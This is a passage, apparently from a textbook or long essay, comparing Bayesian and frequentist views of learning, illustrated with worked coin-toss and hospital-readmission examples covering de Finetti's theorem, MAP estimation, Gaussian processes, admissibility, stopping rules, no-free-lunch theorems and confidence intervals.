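So far we have assumed that the coin has an unknown probability of heads, which nobody will ever observe. De Finetti, who held that beliefs about parameters get their meaning from predictions, showed how to do without this assumption. Suppose a person has beliefs only about the tosses, and judges that their order carries no information. That person then gives HHT, HTH and THH the same probability, and does likewise for the reorderings of any longer sequence. Such beliefs are called exchangeable.

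De Finetti's theorem says what follows if the person holds exchangeable beliefs about an endless sequence of tosses. First, the person must be certain that the share of heads will settle down to some limit, though not what the limit is. Second, the probability that the person gives to any particular sequence with h heads in n tosses is

∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h) dπ(θ),

where π is the person's probability distribution for that limit. This is the formula for someone who has a prior π over an unknown heads probability and treats the tosses as independent once it is fixed. The belief that order is irrelevant thus has the same consequences as a prior over a parameter.

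For example, a forecaster might use the rule (h + 1)/(n + 2) for the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses, without knowing what a prior is. The rule gives HHT a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 and THH a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Reordering any other sequence also leaves its probability unchanged, and the theorem implies a uniform prior. Another forecaster might start at 50% and then always give a 60% chance to a repeat of the last toss. That makes HHT 12% likely and HTH 8% likely, and no prior over a heads probability can reproduce those numbers.

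Exchangeable tosses are generally not independent in the person's beliefs. If they were, three heads would have no effect on the forecast for the fourth toss. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that the dependence comes from the person's information and not from the physical process. Their example is an urn with an unknown mix of white and coloured balls. A person who thinks the order of the draws is irrelevant will forecast as if the mix had been chosen at random, even though it was not.

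The sequence has to be infinite, as *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) explains. Suppose an urn holds one white and one black ball and someone draws both. White-black and black-white are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But drawing two whites or two blacks is impossible, and no prior over θ gives both outcomes zero probability. De Finetti's original 1929 proof covered only binary outcomes. Later versions cover general observations, with an unknown distribution in place of θ. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) concludes from one of these versions that coherent prediction of exchangeable data is equivalent to Bayesian updating on an unknown distribution.

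That is a strong argument for the form of Bayesian learning, but it doesn't supply the prior. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) makes this point about the theorem, but adds that, under mild conditions, the posterior closes in on the observed frequency. Suppose two people start from the same uniform prior, but one has already seen nine heads and nine tails. After three more tosses, all heads, the person without the earlier data puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 80%, and the other puts it at 57%. If they instead see 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, both put it at about 70%.

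The theorem also gives a test of whether a training method can be exactly Bayesian in this sense. If beliefs are exchangeable, forecasts can't depend on the order of the data. SGD usually fails because its final weights depend on the order in which it processes the data. Fortini and Petrone argue that some step-by-step algorithms, including a form of gradient descent, can still be understood as Bayesian forecasting rules whose exchangeability holds only in the long run.

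### A penalty gives the mode, and the mode depends on labels

A more familiar link between ordinary training and Bayes is that penalising squared weights gives the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior. If the prior for a weight w has standard deviation s, its density is proportional to e^(−w²/(2s²)), so minus its logarithm is w²/(2s²) plus a constant. With s = 1, a weight of 0.8 adds 0.32 to the total log loss and a weight of 1.6 adds 1.28. The log loss plus these penalties equals minus the logarithm of the posterior density, up to a constant, so minimising it finds the posterior's highest point.

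MAP estimation is different from posterior inference. As course notes from the University of Edinburgh point out, no rule of probability calls for replacing an unknown parameter with a single estimate. Wilson calls MAP estimation "not at all Bayesian", since it relies entirely on one hypothesis. It can be described as a very crude approximation that replaces the whole posterior with a spike at one parameter setting.

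Another problem with the highest point is that its location depends on how we label the hypotheses. We can describe a coin by its heads probability θ or by its log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)). The log-odds are 0 for a fair coin, 1.39 for θ = 0.8 and 4.60 for θ = 0.99. Each θ strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one log-odds value and vice versa, so the two labels carry the same information.

A density, however, is probability per unit of the label, and the units differ between θ and log-odds. After three heads, the posterior probability is 3.8% that θ lies between 0.98 and 0.99, and 2.1% that it lies between 0.80 and 0.81. Both intervals are 0.01 wide in θ, so the first has the higher density. In log-odds, the first interval is 0.70 wide and the second is 0.064 wide. Their densities are then about 0.05 and 0.33, so the second has the higher density.

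The density over the log-odds is 4θ³ times θ(1 − θ), the rate at which θ changes with the log-odds. This product, 4θ⁴(1 − θ), is highest at θ = 0.8. The MAP estimate of θ is therefore 1 if we maximize the density over the heads probability and 0.8 if we maximize the density over the log-odds, even though the prior, the data and the posterior are the same. Maximizing the density over the angle whose squared sine is θ gives 0.875.

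The posterior predictive is 0.8 under all three labels. Relabelling the coins doesn't move probability from one coin to another, so it can't change an average over them. The log-odds mode gives the same value here because of a special property of Beta distributions. MacKay (1998), in *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation*, studied the choice of label for models whose parameters are probabilities, and found that a many-outcome version of the log-odds can work better than the probabilities themselves.

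*Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) showed how strongly MAP estimates for neural networks can depend on the way the parameters are expressed. For any chosen setting θ₀, re-expressing θ as (θ − θ₀)³ compresses the region around θ₀ so much that the density there becomes infinite. MAP estimation then returns θ₀ whatever the data are. In a milder example, the paper trained a model that sums smooth bumps, once with the usual weights and once with each weight replaced by its reciprocal. The probabilistic model was the same, but training the second version no longer favoured small weights and produced a visibly rougher curve.

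Since we use a network for its predictions, we might look for the most probable function instead of the most probable weights. Qiu and colleagues derived an objective for this by adding a term to the usual penalised loss. The term favours settings where small changes to the weights hardly change the function. Many settings near such a point produce almost the same function, so probability concentrates around that function.

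The first test used artificial data, with a prior and a noise level that exactly matched the process that generated the data. The most probable function had a lower test error than the function given by the most probable weights across a wide range of sample sizes, and it was less prone to fit noise. When the assumed noise was ten times the true level, the method underfitted badly, while ordinary MAP estimation changed little.

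The method has two deeper difficulties. First, a density over functions also needs a unit of measurement. Qiu and colleagues supply one by choosing which inputs count when comparing two functions, and a poor choice increased the test error. The most probable function therefore depends on this choice of inputs, though no longer on how we label the weights. Second, swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their weights, leaves its function unchanged. At weight settings where the two units are identical, this symmetry makes the density over functions infinite regardless of the data, so an exact search for the most probable function would end up there. Almost every neural network has such settings.

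Qiu and colleagues avoid the infinities with an approximation that penalises a network if adding a little random noise to its weights changes its predictions much. Their method had a lower error than ordinary MAP estimation on seven of eight small regression datasets. The gains on images were slight. For a large pretrained network adapted to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy rose from 96.3% to 96.4%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 2.6 to 2.1 percentage points.

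These results suggest that the dependence on how weights are labeled is a serious objection to calling trained weights "the most probable explanation", but a weaker objection to training that way. Qiu and colleagues note that nobody relabels a network's weights halfway through a project, and that researchers have developed their training methods around the usual labels. They also note that the posterior average is the same whether it is computed over weights or functions, and that the most probable function isn't always closer to that average than the most probable weights are.

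### Ridge regression and Gaussian processes

In one case, optimising and averaging give exactly the same predictions. Both methods use a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how strongly the outputs at two inputs should vary together.

Kernel ridge regression chooses the single function that minimises the average squared error on the training data plus λ times a squared norm. The norm is derived from the kernel k and tends to be larger for rougher functions. Gaussian-process regression computes a posterior distribution over functions. Its prior gives the function's values at any finite set of inputs a joint Gaussian distribution with covariances given by k, and it assumes that each observation is the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ².

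Let K be the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, k(x) the list of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs, and y the list of training outputs. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean at x is

k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

where I is the identity matrix. The ridge solution is the same formula with nλ in place of σ². The two curves are identical when λ = σ²/n, an equivalence that Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, trace back to work by Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970.

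We can check this by hand with a single record. Suppose a hospital wants to predict from a patient's age how many days longer than average they will stay, and its only record is a 60-year-old who stayed two days longer. Let the kernel be 4e^(−d²/200), where d is the difference in age, and let the noise variance be 1. At age 60, the Gaussian process predicts 2 × 4/(4 + 1), or 1.6 days. The ridge solution must be some multiple a of the kernel centred on age 60, so it predicts 4a days at that age. Its squared error is (4a − 2)² and its penalty is 4a², since λ = 1. Their sum is smallest at a = 0.4, which also gives a prediction of 1.6 days.

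| Age | Prediction from either method (days above average) | Posterior standard deviation of the Gaussian process (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 70 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 90 | 0.02 | 2.0 |

The last column comes from the posterior variance, k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x). At age 90 both methods predict a nearly average stay, but only the Gaussian process also shows that the data have not reduced the uncertainty about 90-year-olds. The training outputs y don't appear in the variance, so if the 60-year-old had stayed twenty days longer than average, the predictions would change but the last column would not. The variance measures how far a new input is from the training inputs, given the kernel and the noise level. In practice people often choose the kernel's settings by maximising the marginal likelihood, and the outputs then affect the variance through that choice.

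When a model's output is linear in its weights and the posterior is Gaussian, the curve predicted by the most probable weights matches the average prediction over the posterior, because the posterior's peak is also its mean. A neural network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, so the two curves would generally differ even if the posterior over its weights were exactly Gaussian.

Ridge regression can also produce a kind of error bar. Kanagawa and colleagues show that, at any input outside the training data, the square root of the sum of the posterior variance and the noise variance equals the largest error that ridge regression can make if the unknown function and the noise together have a norm of at most 1. At age 70 in the example, this is √(2.8 + 1), or about 2.0 days. For the Gaussian process, this number is the standard deviation of a belief about the next observation, which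 supports statements such as "a 95% chance of lying within two standard deviations", whereas for ridge regression it is a limit on the error for a restricted class of functions, with no probability attached.

The two methods also make different assumptions, even though they produce the same curve. Ridge regression searches among functions of finite norm. With a kernel like the one in this example, the Gaussian-process prior gives that set a probability of zero, because functions drawn from the prior are almost always slightly rougher. Kanagawa and colleagues show that these assumptions don't contradict each other, since functions of finite norm can closely approximate the rougher ones. When the unknown function is as smooth as the prior assumes, both methods approach it at the best possible rate.

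### What goes into the average

Keeping a posterior distinguishes a 50% forecast of heads based on no data from one based on a thousand coin tosses. Both forecasts give the same probability for the next toss, but three heads should change the first a lot and the second very little. The framing also requires an explicit statement of what was assumed before seeing the data, so other people can disagree with the assumption and redo the calculation.

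The prior is harder to state honestly than the coin example suggests. Even a uniform prior expresses an opinion, because, as the blog post *Laplace approximation* points out, uniformity depends on the choice of coordinates. A person who spreads belief evenly over the log-odds from −5 to 5, which covers heads probabilities from 0.7% to 99.3%, forecasts heads at 91% after three heads, compared with 80% under a uniform prior on the heads probability itself. Changing coordinates leaves the posterior predictive the same only if the prior is transformed to match, and choosing a uniform prior in each new set of coordinates changes the prior.

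Hardly anyone has opinions about a network's individual weights. Wilson argues that the prior over functions is what matters, and that a vague prior over weights still strongly favours some functions because of the network's architecture. For example, an image network built to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears has a structured prior over functions even if the prior over its weights is very broad. This is a good reason not to dismiss vague priors over weights. It also means that much of the prior comes from design decisions that nobody made as statements of belief and that are difficult to inspect.

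The posterior also assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. In the coin example, every hypothesis has a fixed heads probability. If fifty heads come first and fifty tails follow, the learner with the uniform prior gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads and is quite confident that θ is close to one half, as it would be if the heads and tails had been mixed. Anyone looking at the sequence would suspect that the coin had been switched, but that possibility had zero prior probability, so no data can make it more probable. Wilson adds that averaging may even do worse as data accumulate if the truth is a combination of hypotheses, because the posterior settles on one of them.

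Finally, the average becomes harder to compute as the number of parameters grows. For the coin it is a one-line integral, and for the two-parameter readmission formula a grid of 100 values per parameter needs only 10,000 evaluations. The same grid with ten parameters would need 10²⁰, and Wilson mentions networks with 30 million parameters. Anyone who wants the average for a large network has to approximate it, so the forecast depends on the approximation as well as on the prior and the data.

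## Two standards for judging a learner

Whether such an average is worth approximating depends on how we judge a learner. Frequentists judge it by its average error over all the datasets it could have been trained on, while Bayesians judge it by what it is rational to believe given the dataset it was trained on. The two standards can lead to different rankings of procedures, and even to different conclusions from the same coin tosses.

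### The risk of an estimate from three tosses

Suppose someone has to estimate a coin's probability of heads, θ, from three tosses, and the loss is the squared difference between the estimate and θ. After k heads, the observed frequency is k/3, and Laplace's rule of succession gives (k + 1)/5 as the Bayesian estimate under a uniform prior.

If the coin is fair, all three tosses match a quarter of the time. The observed frequency is off by 1/2 when all three match and by 1/6 otherwise, so its average squared error is 0.083. The Bayesian estimate is off by 0.3 when all three match and by 0.1 otherwise, so its average squared error is 0.03. If the coin always lands heads, the observed frequency is always right, while the Bayesian estimate is always 0.8, a squared error of 0.04.

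Repeating this for every θ gives a rule's risk function. Risk here is an average over the datasets that a given θ could produce, whereas the hospital's risk was an average over new patients. The risk function is θ(1 − θ)/3 for the observed frequency and (1 − θ + θ²)/25 for the Bayesian estimate. The Bayesian estimate has the lower risk when θ is between about 0.12 and 0.88, and the observed frequency does outside that range.

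| Estimate after k heads in three tosses | Risk at θ = 0.5 | Risk at θ = 1 | Average risk, uniform prior | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency, k/3 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.083 |
| Uniform-prior estimate, (k + 1)/5 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.040 |
| Minimax estimate, (k + 0.87)/4.73 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| 1 if the first toss is heads, otherwise 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.250 |

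Because θ is unknown, we need to reduce each risk function to a single number. A Bayesian averages the risk over the prior, while a cautious frequentist takes its highest value and chooses the minimax estimate, which makes that value as low as possible. The minimax estimate has the same risk at every θ. It is also the Bayesian estimate for a prior that slightly favours very biased coins, and its average risk under a uniform prior is 0.0335, close to the lowest possible value of 0.0333. Efron's *Modern Science and the Bayesian-Frequentist Controversy* describes a frequentist as a Bayesian who tries to do not too badly against any prior, which fits the minimax estimate well.

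### Wald's complete class theorem

One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower for at least one θ. The observed frequency dominates the rule that uses only the first toss, whose risk is three times as high at every θ strictly between 0 and 1. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. The other four rules in the table are all admissible. This includes the rule that ignores the tosses, because no other rule has zero risk when the coin is fair.

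In the 1940s Abraham Wald proved that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule, one with the lowest possible average risk for some prior. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) explain why geometrically in *Bayes with No Shame*. Suppose the coin can only be one of two kinds. Each rule is then a point on a graph whose two coordinates are its risks for the two kinds of coin. Choosing at random between two rules can give any point on the line between them, so the set of achievable points is convex. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge of the set, where lowering one risk means raising the other. A straight line can touch the set at that point and leave the whole set on one side. The slope of the line fixes a pair of weights for which no rule has a lower weighted risk, and these weights, scaled to add up to 1, are the prior.

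The theorem is a serious argument for Bayesian methods because it uses only the frequentist measure of performance. But it guarantees only that a prior exists, and that prior may be absurd. The rule that always answers 0.5 is optimal for someone certain that the coin is fair. The observed frequency is optimal for someone certain that the coin has either two heads or two tails, since it is never wrong for such coins. The first-toss rule is never wrong for these coins either, so an inadmissible rule can be a Bayes rule. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) states that a Bayes rule is admissible if it is the only one for its prior, or if the risk functions are continuous enough and the prior covers every possible parameter value.

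Wald's result also depends on conditions that Duanmu and colleagues describe as strong assumptions of compactness and continuity. A coin poses no difficulty because θ lies between 0 and 1 inclusive. But suppose θ can be any number, and an instrument with bell-shaped errors of variance 1 gives a single reading x. The natural estimate is x, which is admissible under squared error. A bell-shaped prior centred on zero gives an estimate of 0.990x if its standard deviation is 10 and 0.9999x if it is 100, but no prior gives exactly x. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) recounts that Wald dealt with such cases by adding the limits of Bayes rules to the class. Duanmu and colleagues removed the conditions by allowing priors that give some parameter values an infinitesimal weight, larger than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

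Admissibility also depends on the loss. Under log loss, the observed frequency is no longer admissible. Its loss can be infinite after three matching tosses, so its risk is infinite for every coin that can land both ways. Polson and Zantedeschi point out that the Bayesian forecast (k + ½)/(n + 1) dominates it for any number of tosses n.

### A guarantee without a model

Steinhardt, in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, replies that Wald's theorem shows only that every local optimum is Bayesian, which doesn't help in choosing among the optima. Steinhardt would rather have a slightly dominated rule that is close to the best than an admissible rule that is far from it. In the table, for example, the observed frequency is inadmissible under log loss, yet most people would prefer it to always answering 0.5. Steinhardt is also unpersuaded by Dutch book arguments, holding that matching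 reality matters more than internal consistency.

Steinhardt's favourite guarantee comes from online learning, which makes predictions one at a time. Suppose a gambler hears from a billion tipsters before each horse race. The gambler starts by giving every tipster equal weight, bets according to the weighted average of their advice, and after each race multiplies each tipster's weight by a factor that gets smaller as that tipster's loss increases. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a standard bound limits the gambler's total excess loss over the best tipster to √(T ln N / 2) for N tipsters and T races. Over 10,000 races, this is at most about 0.032 per race. Unlike the finite-class bound, which requires independent records, this bound assumes nothing about the races and holds even if someone fixes them to hurt the gambler.

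Steinhardt notes that with log loss, the corresponding strategy is ordinary Bayesian updating, with the tipsters as hypotheses. A Bayesian justifies it by assuming that the data come from the prior, which implies that no method does better on average. The gambler assumes only that some tipster is good, and concludes that the bets will be nearly as good as that tipster's. Steinhardt thinks the Bayesian assumption is rarely true, so the success of Bayesian methods must rest on some other, unstated assumption.

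In the comments, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that Bayesianism was meant as a background theory of knowledge, not a toolbox, and that when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. That may be right, but it doesn't help anyone choose an algorithm beforehand. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) raise a more damaging objection in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. They observe that guarantees of this kind compare a forecaster with the best alternative on data that have already arrived, and provide no information about future cases.

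### Nine heads and three tails under two stopping rules

In these examples the two standards lead to different procedures, and they can also lead to different conclusions from the same data. Suppose two experimenters each get nine heads and three tails and want to know whether the coin is biased towards heads. The first had planned to toss it twelve times, and the second until the third tail.

A common frequentist measure is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the coin is fair. For the first experimenter, more extreme means more heads in twelve tosses. The probability of nine or more is 299/4096, or 0.073. For the second, more extreme means a longer wait for the third tail. The wait is at least twelve tosses if the first eleven contain at most two tails, which has a probability of 67/2048, or 0.033. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the second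 experimenter can reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

A Bayesian gets the same answer for both experimenters. The likelihood of θ is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ for the first and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ for the second, because twelve tosses can produce this result in 220 orders, but only 55 of them end with a tail. The constants cancel when Bayes' rule rescales the posterior. With a uniform prior, both experimenters find a 4.6% probability that the coin favours tails.

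The likelihood principle generalises this. If two results have proportional likelihoods, they are the same evidence about θ, and results that didn't occur are irrelevant. Bayesians who choose the same prior for both experiments follow it automatically. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum argued that frequentists must accept it too, because it follows from two principles that many of them already held. Under the sufficiency principle, two datasets are the same evidence if they agree on a summary that captures all the data's information about θ. Under the conditionality principle, if a random draw decides which experiment to run, the result should be the same evidence as if that experiment had been run without the draw.

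Suppose we pick one of the two stopping rules at random, then get nine heads and three tails. The likelihoods under the two rules are proportional, so knowing which rule we picked adds no information about θ. Sufficiency then implies that the result is the same evidence under either rule. Conditionality implies that it is also the same evidence as it would be if we had used that rule without picking at random, so the stopping rule doesn't affect the evidence about θ.

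Mayo, in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013), rejects the derivation. Mayo argues that conditionality requires us to stop treating an experiment as half of a mixture once we know it took place, but the sufficiency step needs the mixture. A reply in *Statistical Science*, *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014), counters that Birnbaum's version of conditionality only declares two results equivalent and doesn't forbid describing the experiment either way, so Mayo refutes a different principle. Another *Discussion* with the same title (2014) accepts Mayo's reasoning. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, have since applied the proof checker Lean to the subject. A proof checker can settle whether a conclusion follows from a formal principle, but it can't settle which principle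 frequentists ought to accept.

A more practical frequentist reply is that ignoring the stopping rule makes it easy to mislead people. Suppose a researcher collects data in ten equal batches, computes an ordinary p-value on all the data so far after each batch, and stops as soon as one is below 0.05. If there is no effect, the researcher will still report one about 19% of the time. With no limit on the number of batches, the researcher will eventually report one. Anyone who reads many such reports has good reason to ask how the researchers decided when to stop.

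Some quantities meet both standards. One is the marginal likelihood of the tosses under a uniform prior divided by their probability under a fair coin. After nine heads and three tails, this ratio is 1.4 for both experimenters. If the coin is fair, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the experimenter checks it after every toss and can stop at any time. Statisticians call such quantities e-processes, and Polson and Zantedeschi discuss them. Their drawback is that they require more evidence. In twelve tosses, the ratio reaches 20 only with at least eleven heads or eleven tails, whereas the first experimenter's ordinary test needs ten heads.

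### Checking a model against data it might have produced

Anyone who takes the likelihood principle strictly will also find it hard to justify checking a model, because a check compares the observed data with other data the model could have produced. The posterior of the learner that saw fifty heads and then fifty tails gave no sign of a problem, but such a check reveals one. If we draw values of θ from that posterior and simulate 100 tosses with each, the tosses will practically never switch between heads and tails only once, as the observed tosses did.

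Gelman and Shalizi put this kind of check at the centre of Bayesian practice. They reject the standard account, in which a Bayesian starts with probabilities for the competing models and updates them with evidence. In social science, they write, everyone knows that all the models are false, so a prior that reflected this would give the whole set a probability of zero. They treat the prior as one more assumption, which may serve only to stabilise the estimates and can be tested along with the rest of the model.

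Their main example is a study of income and voting in the United States. The first model let states differ in how Republican they were but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the fitted curves against the survey data showed that this assumption was wrong. They then let the effect vary by state in a second model, and learned that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Bayesian averaging let them fit such a detailed model to small samples from many states. But they never computed the probability that either model was true. They moved to the second model because the first had failed the check against the data.

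This brings them close to Mayo, a critic of Bayesian statistics. In Mayo's account, passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that it would probably have exposed an error if there was one. The first experimenter's coin passed as fair because nine heads in twelve tosses falls short of the ten needed to reject fairness. But the test was not severe, since a coin with a 60% chance of heads would also have passed 92% of the time. A thousand tosses would almost certainly have exposed such a coin. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) reports that Gelman considers this version of Bayesianism essentially error-statistical, like Mayo's own approach, and admits that it is underdeveloped.

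Gelman and Shalizi don't think p-values should replace the probabilities of models, since p-values can greatly exaggerate the evidence against a hypothesis. In the coin example, the second experimenter's p-value was 0.033, but someone who starts by giving a fair coin a probability of 50% and spreads the rest evenly over all values of θ will still give the fair coin 41% after nine heads and three tails. If they spread the other half only over coins that favour heads, the 41% becomes 27%. Gelman and Shalizi object to probabilities of whole models partly because these probabilities depend so heavily on such details.

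### Good reasons and reliable instruments

Otsuka (2021), in *Why does statistics matter to philosophy?*, connects the dispute to an older one about knowledge. Internalists consider a belief justified if the person holding it has reasoned well from good reasons. Externalists consider it justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if the person cannot explain why the process is reliable. Otsuka places Bayesian statistics on the internalist side, since a posterior follows by valid reasoning from a prior and a likelihood that the scientist can state. A frequentist test is more like a medical instrument, in that we trust its results because its error rates are low.

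Each side faces a familiar problem. Reasons need further reasons, so an internalist has to justify the prior. One option is a prior meant to contain no information, but Otsuka warns against this for rare diseases. Suppose a test detects 95% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. After a positive result, a patient who started at 50% out of ignorance will conclude that the disease is 95% likely. If one person in a thousand has the disease, the right figure is about 2%. The internalist can instead take the prior from existing data, but then has to justify the choice of data.

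The problem for the externalist is that people may trust an instrument without checking that it works. A test's error rates hold only if its assumptions do, and Otsuka attributes part of the recent failure to reproduce scientific findings to software that returns a p-value without showing those assumptions. Lin (2024), in *Internalist Reliabilism in Statistics and Machine Learning*, denies that frequentist statistics is externalist, arguing that it is concerned with reliability in an unconventional sense that is compatible with internalism. The finite-class bound seems to support Lin, because the hospital derives it from assumptions it can write down and can give the whole argument to anyone who asks.

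Many statisticians use both approaches. In *Why Isn't Everyone a Bayesian?* (1986), Efron granted that Bayesian statistics had the better philosophy but argued that frequentist methods were easier to apply and that Bayesians had trouble being objective. Nearly twenty years later, in *Bayesians, Frequentists, and Scientists*, he guessed that problems with millions of data points and thousands of parameters would need a combination of the two. Gelman writes in his post *Bayesian statistics and machine learning* that machine learning does best with plenty of training data that resemble the test data, and Bayesian inference when data are scarce and the model has to supply much of the structure.

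### No free lunch

Both standards assume something about how observed cases relate to unobserved ones. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, describe what happens without such an assumption.

Suppose the hospital records three yes-or-no facts about each patient: whether the patient is over 65, lives alone, and was admitted in the past year. This gives eight types of patient. Suppose also, for simplicity, that patients of a given type either all come back or all stay home. There are then 2⁸, or 256, possible rules for predicting who comes back. The records cover five of the eight types, and in all five the patients came back exactly when they had been admitted in the past year. That simple rule and seven others fit the records, because the outcomes for the three missing types can be filled in eight ways.

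If the eight rules have equal weight, the records don't help predict whether a patient of an unseen type will return, since four of the rules predict a return and four don't. Whatever the hospital predicts for the three unseen types, it will be wrong about none of them under one rule, one under three rules, two under three rules, and all three under one rule. On average it is wrong half the time. This holds for any learning method, so with equal weights, choosing the rule with the most training errors works as well on unseen types as choosing the one with the fewest. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

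Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, accept the mathematics but dispute the equal weights. Equal weights amount to assuming that learning is impossible, so they are not a neutral starting point. A learner that starts with equal weights on all 256 rules will give an unseen type a 50% chance of returning no matter how many other types it has seen. Wolpert put the burden on users to show that their algorithm suits the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert should justify the equal weights, or any probability distribution over possible worlds.

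They draw a weaker conclusion that needs no weights. Any method that takes only data and returns a rule does badly in some situation where another method does well, so every such method has an inductive bias. Empirical risk minimisation differs because its user must also supply a class of rules, and it has a justification relative to that class. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 independent records from one source, its expected error rate is within 1.9 percentage points of the best rule's, whatever the source. Likewise, a method that picks the rule with the most training errors has an expected error rate within 1.9 points of the worst rule's.

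### What a prior can justify

A prior can provide the missing bias. Suppose a learner gives half its weight to the simple rule about past admissions and spreads the other half evenly over all eight remaining rules. For an unseen type of patient, the evenly spread half is split equally between the two labels, so the simple rule's label gets 50% + 25%, or 75%. A learner that made the same split at the start, over all 256 rules, would give that label 98%, because the five records eliminate all but 8 rules and, with them, most of the evenly spread half.

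The extra confidence comes from the data and the prior together, but there would be none without the prior's preference for the simple rule. Whether this justifies the forecast depends on what the prior represents. Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish two Bayesian attitudes. If the prior expresses what someone really believes, then that person must also believe that Bayesian learning is the best method available, and telling them that all methods are equal is pointless. Most practitioners, however, choose a prior partly for convenience. They can still defend their method if they have reason to think the prior covers the true rule, because theorems show that, for suitable priors, the posterior will then converge on it. In both cases, the argument starts from an assumption about the world that it doesn't itself support.

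Gelman and Shalizi would add that we can often test the assumption. If the records had contradicted the simple rule, the learner would have dropped it. But we can't use the five recorded types to decide how to divide the weight among the eight remaining rules, since all eight agree about every record. We have to base the weights on something else, such as experience with other hospitals or knowledge of why patients return. Arguments that count the goals an AI system might acquire also depend on such weights.

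That other knowledge rests on assumptions too. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that justifying learning from experience by its past success is circular. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers who answer that Hume was looking for one assumption behind all such reasoning, when each case needs only its own local assumption. The hospital only has to show that past admissions are a plausible guide to future ones, not that nature is uniform. This makes justification more manageable, but each local assumption still needs support, and looking for that support eventually leads beyond machine learning to the general problem of induction. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about simplicity. Learning theory can justify a method relative to a class of rules, but it can't justify any class absolutely.

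Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that their account is harder to apply to deep learning. The hospital can list its thousand rules and defend the list. With a neural network, the line between model and method is much less clear, so there may be no well-defined assumption to defend.

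## What an error bar promises

An error bar means something different under each standard. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, whatever that value is. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, given the prior and the data. Many people read a confidence interval as if it were a credible interval. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* suggests that no common statistical procedure is harder to explain than the confidence interval, because it is unclear what the 95% means once actual numbers replace the formula.

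### Two draws from an interval of length 1

Suppose a machine draws two numbers, independently and uniformly, from an interval of length 1 centred on an unknown θ. Each draw is equally likely to fall below or above θ, so the two fall on opposite sides of θ half the time. The span between them is therefore a 50% confidence interval for θ.

Suppose the draws are 2.70 and 3.60. No draw can be more than 0.5 from θ, so two draws on the same side of θ are at most 0.5 apart. These are 0.9 apart, so the "50%" interval between them must contain θ. If the draws are 3.10 and 3.15, θ could be anywhere from 2.65 to 3.60, and the interval covers only a small part of that range.

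With a flat prior, the posterior is spread evenly over the range of θ values that are consistent with the draws, so the probability that θ lies in the span is the fraction of that range the span covers.

| Draws | Values of θ still possible | Posterior probability that θ lies between the draws | Central 50% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.10 and 3.15 | 2.65 to 3.60 | 5% | 2.89 to 3.36 |
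| 3.00 and 3.25 | 2.75 to 3.50 | 33% | 2.94 to 3.31 |
| 2.70 and 3.60 | 3.10 to 3.20 | 100% | 3.125 to 3.175 |

The credible interval narrows as the draws become more informative, while the span widens.

Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, illustrate this with a lost submarine. Two bubbles rise from random points along its hull, and rescuers must find the hatch at its centre. Neyman, who invented confidence intervals, would not give the rescuers a probability that any particular interval contains the hatch. He advised stating that the interval contains the true value and acting accordingly, knowing that such statements are right half the time. A Bayesian with a flat prior would give the rescuers a probability of 5%, 33% or 100%, depending on the bubbles.

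Neyman preferred procedures that include false values as rarely as possible. By that standard, the best 50% procedure here reports the span between the two draws if they are less than 0.5 apart, and otherwise the whole range of values θ could have. Morey and colleagues object that this throws away important information. Draws of 3.10 and 3.15 give the same interval as draws of 2.65 and 3.60, from 3.10 to 3.15, but θ is certain to be in it only in the second case. The credible interval also contains θ in exactly half of all samples, but it ranks lower by Neyman's standard because it includes false values more often.

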